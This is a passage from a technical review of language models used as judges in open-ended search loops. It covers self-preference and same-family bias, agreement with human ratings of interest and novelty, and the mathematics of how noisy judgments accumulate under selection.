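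Chen and colleagues found much larger biases in small models. When paired with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. They conclude that larger models favor themselves less, but the small model may have been unable to judge the responses. Suppose the reference panel picks a weak model's responses in 10% of comparisons. If that model judges at random, it will pick its own responses half the time and receive a bias score of 40 points, even though it has no preference for them.

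This problem may affect much of the earlier research. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Roytburg and colleagues (2026) attribute nearly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in telling good responses from bad ones. Switching to a judge from another family won't help a loop's designer if that judge is equally unable to tell candidates apart.

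### Measures that disagree

The judges in the medical study were current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and they could clearly tell answers apart. Ansari and colleagues report three measures of self-preference. The first is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own. The second, the main one, is how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than the other judges rank it. The third makes the same comparison with scores from 0 to 5. The table also shows how many competitors a judge's answers beat in the other judges' rankings, calculated from the first two measures.

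| Judge | Competitors beaten, own ranking | Competitors beaten, other judges' rankings | Places gained | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 48% | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62% | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56% | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 86% | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 20% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
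| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 51% | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14% | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Which judge is the most partial depends on the measure: Opus 5 by wins, Sol by places and Gemini 3.7 Flash by points. Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them three-quarters of a point lower. Terra is probably a strict marker that gave the competing answers even lower scores. The points measure doesn't correct for strictness, whereas the term δ in *Play Favorites* does.

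The relevant measure depends on how a loop uses the judge's verdict. If candidates compete directly, Terra would favour its own candidates. If each candidate needs a fixed score to enter the archive, Terra's candidates would do worse with Terra as the judge than with the average of the other seven judges.

Judges also favoured the other model from their own developer. On average, they ranked answers from their developer's two models 1.27 places higher than judges from other developers did. Ansari and colleagues point out that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. But without any preference for the other model, it would have been only about 0.6 places. Together, the two averages imply that judges favoured the other model's answer by a little over one place, nearly as much as their own. Using a different model from the same developer as the judge would therefore remove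 very little of the bias.

The size of the preference depends on the task. In simulated consultations with patients, the average preference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw, and Sol's preference fell from 2.94 to 0.89. Changing the medical specialty made much less difference than changing the judge. Ansari and colleagues ran each judgment only once, and their physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers. The results show that judges favour their own answers more than the panel does, but a judge could sometimes be right to do so.

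### Research proposals and creative ideas

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the evidence closest to an open-ended loop. IdeaScientist is a group of agents that looks for a gap in existing research, borrows a solution from another field and writes a proposal. Five models judged its proposals alongside those of rival systems. To calculate each judge's excess self-preference, the researchers took the difference between its rating of systems built on its own family and the other judges' average rating of those systems, then subtracted its average difference across all systems. The subtraction keeps a judge that rates every system generously from counting as biased towards its own family.

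By this measure, Qwen3.6-27B's self-preference was negligible and lower than Claude Opus 4.8's. But the measure understates the bias, because the average across all systems includes the judge's own family. If a third of the systems belong to that family, subtracting the average removes a third of the preference.

Judges with lower self-preference also didn't agree more closely with the other judges on individual proposals. Correlations with the average of the other four judges were 0.78 for GPT-5.4, 0.77 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemma 4 31B, 0.71 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.67 for GPT-OSS-120B.

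Qwen3.6-27B wrote the proposals for the trained version of IdeaScientist, supplied the scores used to train it, and served as the final judge. It gave the trained version 74.6 and the untrained version 73.5. In blind comparisons, human annotators preferred the trained version more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 1.1-point gain in the judge's scores could come from better proposals or from training the system to match the judge's preferences.

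Creative ideas of a few words leave less room for a recognisable style. In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash for uses of a fork, a wallet, soap, a cotton swab and a paperclip. The models produced 300 uses of about five words each, some meant to be ordinary and others as creative as possible, and then scored and ranked the whole set. The researchers conclude that no model favoured its own ideas.

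The study's main evidence against self-preference is that the judges agreed with one another, with average correlations between 0.77 and 0.87. But these correlations mostly reflect how easily judges can tell ordinary uses from creative ones, and a judge could do that as well as the others while still scoring its own ideas slightly higher. The spread between judges is a better indication. When the judges scored all the uses for an object at once, their average scores for each model's ideas had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.16 on the five-point scale. If three judges agreed exactly and the fourth added a bonus to its own ideas, that spread would allow a bonus of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points. The study therefore rules out a large preference, but not one big enough to change the order of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose averages were 0.09 points apart.

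Chae and colleagues tested for self-preference without using the models' own wording. Ten models each chose 20 items from a fixed list of 200 story ingredients, such as events and characters, and did this 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections for originality and three other qualities. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 out of 7 and the others 3.79, but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. A regression that adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections found a self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 when the researchers excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. At least 81% of these two judges' ratings on each quality fell on two neighbouring scores. On originality, the remaining eight judges underrated their own selections by 0.13 points.

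Biases in opposite directions can average out to near zero. In a version of the regression that kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary by judge, none of the averages differed significantly from zero, but the preferences varied widely between judges, with standard deviations of 0.41 to 0.63 points. A loop that relies on one of these judges could still be noticeably biased for or against its own candidates.

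### Why a judge might favour related text

Judges may prefer answers from their own family because text from a related model tends to be easier for them to predict. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability that each judge gave to the word fragments in the first 400 characters of each answer. The typical probability per fragment was about 50% for answers from the judge's own family and 25% for other answers.

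Awuni and colleagues then added the difference in predictability to a regression that already controlled for quality, length and style. The same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In an otherwise even contest, the same-family answer's estimated chance of winning would fall from about 57% to 53%. More predictable answers also did better in general. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because predictable answers may also be clearer or better. Testing for a causal effect would require an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

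Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity doesn't explain self-preference. Each model had characteristic tastes in story ingredients, so its own selections should have seemed familiar, yet on average the judges didn't favour their own. But all the selections used the same prewritten sentences, so the test didn't involve the kind of familiarity that Awuni and colleagues measured. If judges respond to predictable wording, the preference should disappear when the models' own wording is removed, as it did here.

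Style is closely related to predictability. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same style. With an "attractive" style, bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Bias was also small in two models further trained on the same conversations, at 2.1 points for the Llama model and 1.1 for the Qwen model, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for their developers' own chat versions. Both changes may also have made the responses more equal in quality, which makes a judge that often guesses appear less biased. Awuni and colleagues found no link between their measure of style and the judges' choices, but that measure captured broad similarity of wording and meaning, not habits such as using bullet points.

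Judges might also favour their own answers because they recognise them. A 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, cited by Chae and colleagues, found that models that were better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. But when Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer, on 200 questions from the medical study, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. If recognition were the main cause, the bias should have risen, unless the judges already knew which answers were theirs.

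Telling judges who made the work has a different effect. Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", and half of these labels were false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, and 0.53 points higher for originality. The true author made no detectable difference. Six of the ten judges gave work labelled as their own higher scores than in blind judging, and gave work labelled as another model's lower scores.

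The effect also appeared on 90 full research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised scores for novelty by 0.24 points and excitement by 0.21 on a ten-point scale, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A company's model name may not identify the work as the judge's own, which would explain why names had so little effect in the medical study. A loop should therefore keep authorship out of the prompt, including indirect signs such as a request for a verdict in the same conversation in which the model wrote the candidate.

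### When the preference cancels out

Suppose a judge adds the same bonus, *B*, to every candidate from its own family. If one model writes all the candidates, every comparison is between two candidates with the bonus:

(*q*₁ + *B*) − (*q*₂ + *B*) = *q*₁ − *q*₂

*q*₁ and *q*₂ are the candidates' ratings without the bonus. The bonus doesn't change the winner. With a fixed cutoff of *T*, a candidate passes if *q* + *B* is at least *T*, so the bonus has the same effect as lowering the cutoff to *T* − *B*.

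A self-preference bonus can fill an archive much faster. In a hypothetical loop where unbiased ratings are normally distributed with a mean of 6 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of candidates would pass a cutoff of 7. If the judge adds half a point to every rating, about 31% would pass. The designer can restore the original rate by raising the cutoff to 7.5.

No cutoff fixes the problem if an unrelated model or a person also contributes candidates. If the two writers are equally good, the judge admits 31% of the related writer's candidates and still admits 16% of the other's. In direct comparisons, the related writer wins 64% of the time instead of 50%. The same problem arises if someone replaces the generator halfway through a run, because new candidates from one family compete with archived ones from another. Each win also gives the favoured writer more material for later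 rounds, so even a small preference may grow.

The medical results support QD-Rec's choice of a judge from a different developer than the writer's, since that judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, had the second-largest preference for its own answers. But Claude Sonnet 5 writes every reason, so a uniform bonus for the judge's own writing would have cancelled out in QD-Rec's blind comparisons even if the same model had done both jobs. Using separate developers helps more with the scores and the novelty check.

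The assumption of a uniform bonus may be wrong. If judges reward text that they find predictable, the bonus will vary between candidates from the same writer and won't cancel out. The most conventional candidates would get the largest bonus, which is the opposite of what an open-ended search needs. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured predictable answers, but they studied ordinary chatbot answers. No one has tested whether the effect also lowers the scores of unusual tasks or research ideas.

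Self-preference can also be small compared with other errors. When Sternlicht and colleagues reworded their question about novelty, the share of pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea to its own rose by 28.6 percentage points. A designer with one generator would probably gain more from testing the prompt than from switching to a judge from another model family.

### Panels from several families

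When models from several families compete, a common remedy is to average the verdicts of judges from different families. Awuni and colleagues used a panel with one judge from each of their four families as the standard. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different outcome from this standard in 18.5% of comparisons. Using only the Qwen judge changed 22.1% of outcomes, and using only the Gemma judge changed 58.3%. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4%.

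These figures reflect more than family preference. The Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed, which probably explains most of its disagreement with the panel. Balance also doesn't guarantee accuracy. On pairs where two human annotators agreed, the panel matched them 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common human verdict.

Averaging scores across judges reduces self-preference but doesn't necessarily remove it. If one of four judges adds a bonus of *B* to its own family's outputs, the average bonus is *B*/4. If two competing families each have a judge on the panel, their bonuses cancel only if they are equal. In the medical study, Sol moved its own answers up by 2.94 places and Claude Sonnet 5 by only 0.65, so a panel of these two would still favour Sol. A person's idea would get no family bonus, which would put it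 at a disadvantage against ideas from any model whose family has a judge on the panel.

A stricter rule is to exclude any judge related to either candidate. Gemini could judge between a Claude idea and a GPT idea, for example, though it may have other biases, and unrelated models often make the same mistakes. If human ratings are available, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the self and family bonuses and subtracting them from the judge's scores. The estimates should come from the kind of candidate the loop compares, since the bonuses in *Play Favorites* varied with the criterion and the task.

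Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 vision-language models caption 4,500 images and score their own and each other's captions. All 12 favoured their own, after the scores were adjusted for caption quality and how strict each judge was. The adjusted scores measure how far a judge stands out from the others in standard deviations, rather than how many points it adds. InternVL2.5-8B's self-preference was 3.02 standard deviations, close to the maximum possible with 12 judges, but this could be a small difference in points if the other judges nearly agreed.

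Some models also favoured others in the same family, including members of the LLaVA family of open models. Koyama and colleagues suggest that reused components and overlapping training data cause this. They then used a statistical procedure to select and weight a group of judges, and report that combining them reduced the preferences while maintaining performance. If shared components and data do cause the bias, models from different companies that share them may also favour each other's outputs. Having every judge rate a sample from every generator before the search begins would reveal this bias.

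## Comparison with human ratings and choices

Human ratings give a standard that doesn't depend on any model. But people disagree about what is interesting, so even a perfect judge would disagree with many of them. A judge's agreement with people is therefore hard to interpret until we know how often people agree with one another.

### How much agreement is possible

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.5's judgments of research reports with those of human experts. The paper's system combines concepts from published papers into ideas that few researchers would be likely to propose. AI agents ran small experiments on these ideas and on ideas from other sources, then wrote up the results. Fifty experts in computer science or AI, all with graduate degrees, each compared one pair of reports, with five experts assigned to each of ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with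 individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time.

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other if it is closer to the majority view than a typical expert is. Suppose an expert picks the more popular report with probability *p*. Two experts then agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

which is 0.58 when *p* is 0.7. A judge that always picked the more popular report would agree with an individual expert 70% of the time, and no judge could be expected to do better. GPT-5.5 came close to that limit. With only ten pairs, though, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement runs from 54% to 80%, so it may be no better than another expert. The experts were also comparing reports on general research criteria, not on how interesting they were.

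In Abdullahu and Grabner's study, five people saw each pair of photographs and chose the more interesting one. At least four of them agreed on 56.3% of pairs, compared with the 37.5% expected if everyone had chosen at random. GPT-4o matched the majority on 66.2% of pairs.

A sixth person would have matched that majority about 64% of the time, if the share of people who prefer the first image follows a beta distribution (a smooth curve between 0 and 1) across pairs. On pairs where at least four people agreed, GPT-4o matched the majority 73.8% of the time, and a sixth person would have done so about 70% of the time. On the other pairs, the figures are 56.5% for GPT-4o and about 55% for a sixth person. By this rough estimate, GPT-4o predicted the majority about as well as one more person would.

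The comparison overstates GPT-4o's performance because it leaves out the 36% of pairs on which the model chose the second image in both orders. Counting those pairs as half right lowers its score to about 60%. The human standard was also easy to meet. Participants earned one cent per answer, and some gave explanations as short as "Very nice". If some answered carelessly, a model could match a typical participant and still do worse than an attentive one.

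### Average ratings of mathematics problems

Averaging many people's ratings removes much of the disagreement. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 crowdworkers with college mathematics experience to rate ten problems each for interest and difficulty, from 0 to 100. Participants had to think about each problem for at least a minute before rating it. The 18 problems in the full set were eight from American school competitions, a handwritten variant of each, and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" Twelve language models rated the same problems 20 times each.

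The researchers compared average ratings using R², the share of the variation in one set of averages that the other set predicts. For interest, R² between models and people ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, and Mistral's models had the highest values. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random halves, the R² between the halves averaged 0.72.

The best models therefore predicted the participants' average ratings slightly better than one half of the participants predicted the other. A higher score was still possible, because averages from half the participants are noisier than averages from all of them. The R² of 0.72 between the halves corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average over all participants then has a reliability of about 0.92, so a judge that knew the true average opinion would reach an R² of about 0.92. The best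 models scored below that but far above a single participant, whose ratings would predict only about a quarter of the variation in the averages, given about 15 raters in each half.

The choice of problems also made a high R² easier to reach. One problem was "28 + 13", which is obviously less interesting than a competition problem, and in a set of only 18, one such item can raise R² considerably.

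### The spread of opinion

An average interest rating of 50 may come from people who all find a problem mildly interesting, or from a group where half love it and half are bored. Suppose four people give ratings of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model answers 50 every time. The averages match, but the model's ratings would have to move by 30, 10, 10 and 30 points to match the people's. The mean of these moves, 20 points, is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of ratings.

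Mishra and colleagues found an average distance of 9.5 points between random halves of the participants. For single models, the distance ranged from 12.4 for Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, to 21.2 for GPT-5 and 21.9 for OpenAI's o3. A lack of variety explains only part of these distances, since a model that rated every problem 15 points too high would also have a distance of about 15, and its R² would be unaffected.

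The researchers found more direct evidence that the models' opinions vary too little. They asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important 11 factors, such as an elegant solution or a surprising result, were in making a problem interesting. For every factor, the competitors' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". When asked 50 times, most models used only one or two of the possible answers for each factor.

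Making a model's answers more random can hide this lack of variety without fixing it. Mistral 7B's distance from the human ratings was 12.4 at a temperature of 1.0 but 19.0 at 0.3, so much of its seemingly human variety came from random sampling. Random sampling doesn't reproduce consistent tastes, such as one person's tendency to enjoy geometry problems. Asking a model to play different people may not help either. Abdullahu and Grabner told GPT-4o to answer as eight people who varied in gender, continent and age. All eight gave the same answers on the 116 image pairs that remained after order effects were removed.

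Combining models worked better. Mishra and colleagues tried all 4,083 combinations of two or more of their 12 models. The best one, three Mistral models and o3, had a distance of 9.07. When the researchers chose the combination on some of the 18 problems and tested it on others, the distance was 9.13, so the low distance is probably not just luck from picking the best of so many combinations. The models have to differ from one another, since GPT-5 and o3 together had a distance of 20.6.

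If a loop then averages the combined ratings into a single score, it loses the variety again. In Picbreeder, by contrast, one visitor who liked an image could publish it, whatever the others thought. A loop could imitate this by admitting any candidate that at least one of several different judges rates highly, though it would also admit more mistakes.

### Interest and difficulty

The models' interest ratings followed their difficulty ratings closely. The R² between the two was 0.96 for o3, 0.93 for QwQ 32B and 0.90 for DeepSeek R1, all of which reason at length before answering. For the human participants, it averaged 0.47.

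The true gap is probably smaller, because Mishra and colleagues calculated the human figure separately for each person, from ten pairs of ratings, but the models' figures from averages of 20 responses per problem. Averaging reduces random error, which usually strengthens a correlation.

Nobody has tested why reasoning models link the two so closely. They may use the amount of work a problem takes as a sign of both. On the school competition problems, the reasoning models wrote more before high interest ratings than before low ones. This pattern disappeared on Olympiad problems, perhaps because those take a lot of work just to understand. The models also gave both ratings in the same response, so one could have influenced the other.

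The Olympiad competitors had different reasons for finding a problem interesting. The three they chose most often were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution.

A judge that rates problems as interesting because they are difficult could fill an archive with problems that are merely longer or messier. One of the handwritten variants in the study changes 9901 × 101 − 99 × 10101 to 999001 × 1001 − 999 × 1001001. The new calculation takes more work, but the same trick solves it. A search that produces variations on existing problems can keep making changes like this indefinitely.

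### Theorems that mathematicians single out

Ratings depend on how the researcher words the question. Gangloff avoided this by using choices that mathematicians had already made in their work. In Mathlib, a library of machine-checked mathematics, the chosen theorems were those that contributors had listed as a file's main results, that curators had put on lists such as "100 theorems", or that had acquired a name. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rated each theorem's interest from 0 to 9 without seeing its name.

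The judge's accuracy fell as the alternatives became more similar to the theorem that mathematicians had chosen:

| Mathematicians' choice | Alternatives | Judge ranks the choice first | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem on a curated list | Another theorem from the same subfield | 81.4% | 50% |
| Main result of a file | Another theorem from the same subfield | 75.9% | 50% |
| Result stated in a paper's introduction | Another result from the same paper | 66.9% | 50% |
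| Theorem singled out in Mathlib | A lemma from the same file, mostly of similar size | 65% | 50% |
| Theorem singled out in Mathlib | Several close variants | 45% | 26% |

The figure for research ideas is similar to those in the middle rows. Gangloff cites a 2024 study by Gu and Krenn in which GPT-4o correctly distinguished ideas that experts found interesting from other ideas about 67% of the time. A model trained on the experts' ratings scored 64%.

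Gangloff also had Llama 3.1 70B rate the Mathlib theorems. Its scores agreed closely with those of Qwen, a model from a different developer (rank correlation 0.895), but both judges missed some of the same information. Adding simple measurements of the statement and proof, such as the length of the chain of earlier results behind a theorem, improved on either judge alone, and raised Qwen's accuracy for main results from 75.9% to 81.3%. The library runs from routine lemmas to famous theorems, so the judges' agreement on it doesn't show that they would agree on close variants.

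The judge's success doesn't seem to come from remembering famous papers. On papers posted after Qwen's release, it picked out the results stated in the introduction 70.2% of the time, slightly more often than on comparable older papers.

The judge did much worse on definitions. It ranked a file's main definitions above others only 54.9% of the time, while measures of how much later work used each definition reached 67.7%. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. A newly proposed definition has no later uses yet, so a judge has little evidence of its value. Some Picbreeder images posed the same problem because much of their value lay in the images that visitors later bred from them.

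Differences in taste between mathematicians are probably not the main cause of these errors. A single weighting of the measurements kept 91% to 99% of their above-chance accuracy for each of the three kinds of choice in Mathlib. Individual authors had small but stable preferences of their own. The finding covers only what the measurements capture, so mathematicians may still disagree about qualities such as elegance.

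### Why close variants are hard

The close variants included generalisations and trivial changes, and an automated prover had proved each one. The 45% in the table leaves out the trivial changes. With them included, the judge ranked the original first in 34% of groups, compared with 21% by chance.

Qwen judged variants it had written itself, so self-preference may have lowered its score, although all the statements were in the same formal language. There is also no human score for comparison, because nobody asked mathematicians to choose between these variants and the original theorem they had singled out. Some might have preferred a generalisation.

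Similar candidates lower a judge's accuracy as well as its reliability. Suppose the true interestingness of candidates is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, and the judge adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of *e* to each. The probability that it ranks two random candidates correctly is

1/2 + (1/π) arctan(σ/*e*)

If the candidates vary twice as much as the judge's errors, the judge is right 85% of the time. If they vary half as much as its errors, the same judge is right only 65% of the time, and at a quarter as much, 58%. A loop that makes small changes repeatedly uses its judge to compare candidates with close relatives, which is where candidates vary least. A high score on a varied test set is therefore weak evidence of the judge's accuracy inside the loop.

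*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports the same pattern for general answers to open-ended questions. Model judges' ratings correlated less with human ratings when the answers were of similar quality, and also when the human raters disagreed. Any judge that makes random errors would show part of the drop for answers of similar quality.

Machine-written problems may be another difficult case. Mishra and colleagues had 30 new participants rate 24 problems written by three models. None of the 12 judges' ratings correlated with the human averages at more than 0.336 (R² = 0.11), and the models that best predicted ratings of the human-written problems were not reliably better than the others here. This set had no problem as simple as "28 + 13", which had made the earlier set easier to judge. Only 15 people rated each problem, so the human averages were noisy, and 24 problems are too few for a precise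 estimate. Still, the judge in an open-ended loop usually rates machine-written candidates, and the evidence that judges can predict human interest in these is much weaker than for human-written problems.

### Reluctance to give extreme scores

*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on RINoBench, a set of 1,381 machine-learning research ideas with human novelty scores from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The models read summaries of related papers and then scored ideas from the test portion. They mostly gave scores of 3 or 4. Five of the six never correctly gave a 1 or a 5, and Gemini 3 Pro rarely did.

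Their average error was only 0.8 to 1.0 points, but a judge can achieve that by scoring every idea near the middle of the scale. For example, if people give ten ideas the scores 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, a program that always answers 3 has an average error of 0.9.

The models' written explanations were better than their scores. They included roughly 60% to 80% of the points that human experts made about what was new or already known. In one example, people gave an idea a 1 because it added nothing new to existing work on neural networks. Opus 4.5 also noted that the core components were well established, but gave it a 3.

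Schopf and colleagues conclude that models contain more information about an idea's novelty than their scores show. They trained a simple classifier to predict the human score from open models' internal activity at the end of their reasoning. The classifier identified ideas at the extremes more often than prompting did. Its macro-F1, averaged over the five scores, was 25.2, compared with 17.1 for the best of the six prompted models, though its average error was still about one point. Because the classifier learned from human scores, some of the gain may come from learning how often people use each number.

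A loop can still work with scores bunched in the middle if they rank candidates correctly, but whole-number scores produce many ties. If a judge gives 60% of candidates a 3 and the rest a 4, two random candidates tie 52% of the time. Gangloff's judge reduces ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. This makes the scores finer but doesn't correct the order when the judge is wrong. In examples that Schopf and colleagues selected to illustrate the problem, Opus 4.5 gave a 4 to three ideas that people had scored 2, 4 and 5, so any cutoff would accept or reject all three.

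## How judging errors accumulate in theory

In an open-ended loop, a wrong verdict changes which candidates become the parents of later ones. Some of these errors fade within a few generations, and others grow. Small mathematical models can show why, although most of their numbers are assumptions.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

Suppose a generator writes *K* candidates, a judge rates each once, and the loop keeps the highest-rated one. The candidates' true interestingness is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the judge adds an independent, normally distributed error to each rating. The reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences in true interestingness, so the ratings have standard deviation σ/√ρ.

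Let κ be the average value of the highest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. The winner's rating then lies κσ/√ρ above the average rating. Only a fraction ρ of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. The expected true gain is therefore

ρ × κσ/√ρ = κσ√ρ

GPT-4o-mini had a reliability of 0.58 in Yagubyan's repeated trials. When a judge with that reliability picks a winner from four candidates, the winner is on average 0.78σ better than a typical candidate, compared with 1.03σ for a perfect judge. Judged by its rating, the winner's lead is 1.35σ, an overestimate of 0.57σ known as the winner's curse. Animal breeders use the same calculation, the breeder's equation, to predict how much of the selected parents' lead their offspring will inherit.

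In this model, random error slows the search but doesn't reverse it. The loop needs about 1.31 (1/√0.58) times as many generations to make the same progress. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, modelled this slowdown for tournaments, in which the best-scoring of several candidates becomes a parent. Their predictions matched simulations in which the goal was to fill a string of bits with ones. *Let's Get Ready to Rumble* gives an approximate version of their formula, which multiplies the number of generations by the same factor, 1/√ρ. The population must also be larger by that factor, so the total number of evaluations rises by a factor of 1/ρ, or 1.72 in this example.

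A larger population can sometimes cancel the noise completely. Rattray and Shapiro, in *Noisy Fitness Evaluation in Genetic Algorithms and the Dynamics of Learning*, studied a scheme in which an item's chance of becoming a parent rises exponentially with its score. If selection is weak, the population has to grow from *N*₀ to

*N* = *N*₀ exp((β*e*)²)

where β is the strength of selection and *e* is the standard deviation of the noise. With β*e* = 0.5, for example, a population 28% larger removes the effect. In an infinite population, noise has no effect at all under this scheme, because overestimates and underestimates cancel exactly.

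The slowdown gets worse as the candidates become more alike. In the earlier example, halving their spread cut reliability from 0.58 to 0.26. It also cuts the gain from choosing among four candidates from 0.78σ to 0.26σ, where σ is the original spread. A perfect judge's gain would only halve. A search that narrows in on one kind of item can therefore stall. *Noisy Optimization* (2014) notes that evolution strategies, which search by repeated random variation, may never converge under noise, and that scoring each item more and more times can restore convergence.

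But when candidates still vary widely, rating each one more times may be less useful than rating more candidates. With 20 ratings, for example, rating four candidates five times each gives an expected gain of 0.96σ, while rating 20 candidates once each gives 1.42σ. Adding candidates is the better choice here unless producing one takes far more resources than judging it.

All of this assumes the judge's error is equally large for every candidate. If it isn't, choosing the highest rating favours candidates the judge rates erratically, because they are more likely to get an extreme score. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* shows that which item wins can then depend on the selection rule. Unusual candidates might benefit from choosing the highest rating if the judge is less sure about them, but so would confusing ones.

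### When the better-looking candidate is worse

Many loops keep the current item, the incumbent, unless a new candidate seems better. That sounds safe, but it can steadily make things worse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analysed this rule for language models that rewrite their own instructions and test each rewrite on a small set of questions. In their model, the measured gain of candidate *k* is

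measured gain = Δₖ + *c* + ηₖ

Δₖ is the true effect of candidate *k* compared with the incumbent. These effects have mean μ and standard deviation *s*. The error *c* is the same for all candidates in a generation, because the loop compares them with the same incumbent on the same questions. The error ηₖ is specific to candidate *k*. The shared error can't change which candidate ranks first, but it can make them all appear better than the incumbent or all appear worse.

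The best-scoring candidate's score overstates its gain for the reason given above. Accepting the candidate only if it beats the incumbent increases the overstatement when most candidates are harmful. For example, a single candidate that is truly worse than the incumbent by *e*, where *e* is also the standard deviation of the measurement error, passes the test 16% of the time. When it passes, its measurement error averages 1.53*e*, so the loop records an average gain of 0.53*e* while losing *e*.

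Hu and Tang then consider a loop that measures everything again in each generation and whose candidates are all equally harmful (*s* = 0, μ below zero). If the loop accepts a candidate with probability *p*, it loses |μ|*p* per generation on average, even though every accepted change looks like an improvement.

For example, suppose a generator offers four candidates at a time, each 0.6 points less interesting than the incumbent on a ten-point scale, and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.6. The judge will rate at least one of the four above the incumbent in half of all generations (1 − 0.84⁴). Over ten generations, the true quality falls by about 3 points, while the recorded gains add up to about 1.8. With one candidate per generation, the loss would be only about 1 point. Extra candidates help when some of them are good, but here they only make it more likely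 that a worse candidate replaces the incumbent.

One remedy is to demand a margin. If the errors are independent, the margin that maximises the expected gain of a single generation is

τ = −μ*e*²/*s*²

If candidates are on average 1 point worse than the incumbent, and both their spread and the judge's error are 1 point, a candidate should replace the incumbent only if the judge scores it at least 1 point higher. If the judge's error doubles, the required margin rises to 4 points. A margin of zero, which accepts any candidate that seems better, is optimal only when the average candidate is as good as the incumbent.

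The formula requires knowing μ, *s* and *e*, and it ignores how the current choice affects later generations. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) raises the second concern about older versions of this rule. Those versions improved single steps on some problems, but it was unclear whether they shortened the whole search. A large margin also rejects small real improvements, which may be most of the improvements available.

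How much this matters for open-ended search depends on how often new candidates are worse than what they would replace. In Hu and Tang's runs, most rewrites after the first were harmful. Occasionally accepting a worse item does less harm in a search for variety, since that item can still lead to something new. *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018) includes an example in which noise helps the search.

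### Stored scores and lucky incumbents

The downhill drift in the last example depends on the loop rating the incumbent accurately in every generation. Many loops instead store the score an item received when it arrived. An item whose score was too high by chance then becomes hard to replace.

Suppose an incumbent's true quality is 6 but the judge once gave it 7.2. The judge's error again has a standard deviation of 0.6. The table compares how often a candidate would replace this incumbent if the loop kept the old score with how often it would if the judge rated the incumbent again.

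| Candidate's true quality | Old score kept | Incumbent rated again |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 (better) | 16% | 76% |
| 5.4 (worse) | 0.1% | 24% |

The lucky score blocks most improvements, but also nearly every change for the worse. Hu and Tang describe a similar effect, which they call lock-in, in loops that reuse the same test questions. An incumbent chosen partly because it happened to suit those questions keeps that advantage in every later comparison. Lock-in weakens if new candidates inherit the advantage, as a rewrite that keeps the lucky phrasing might. Their model doesn't determine which effect is larger, and they present lock-in only as a possible mechanism.

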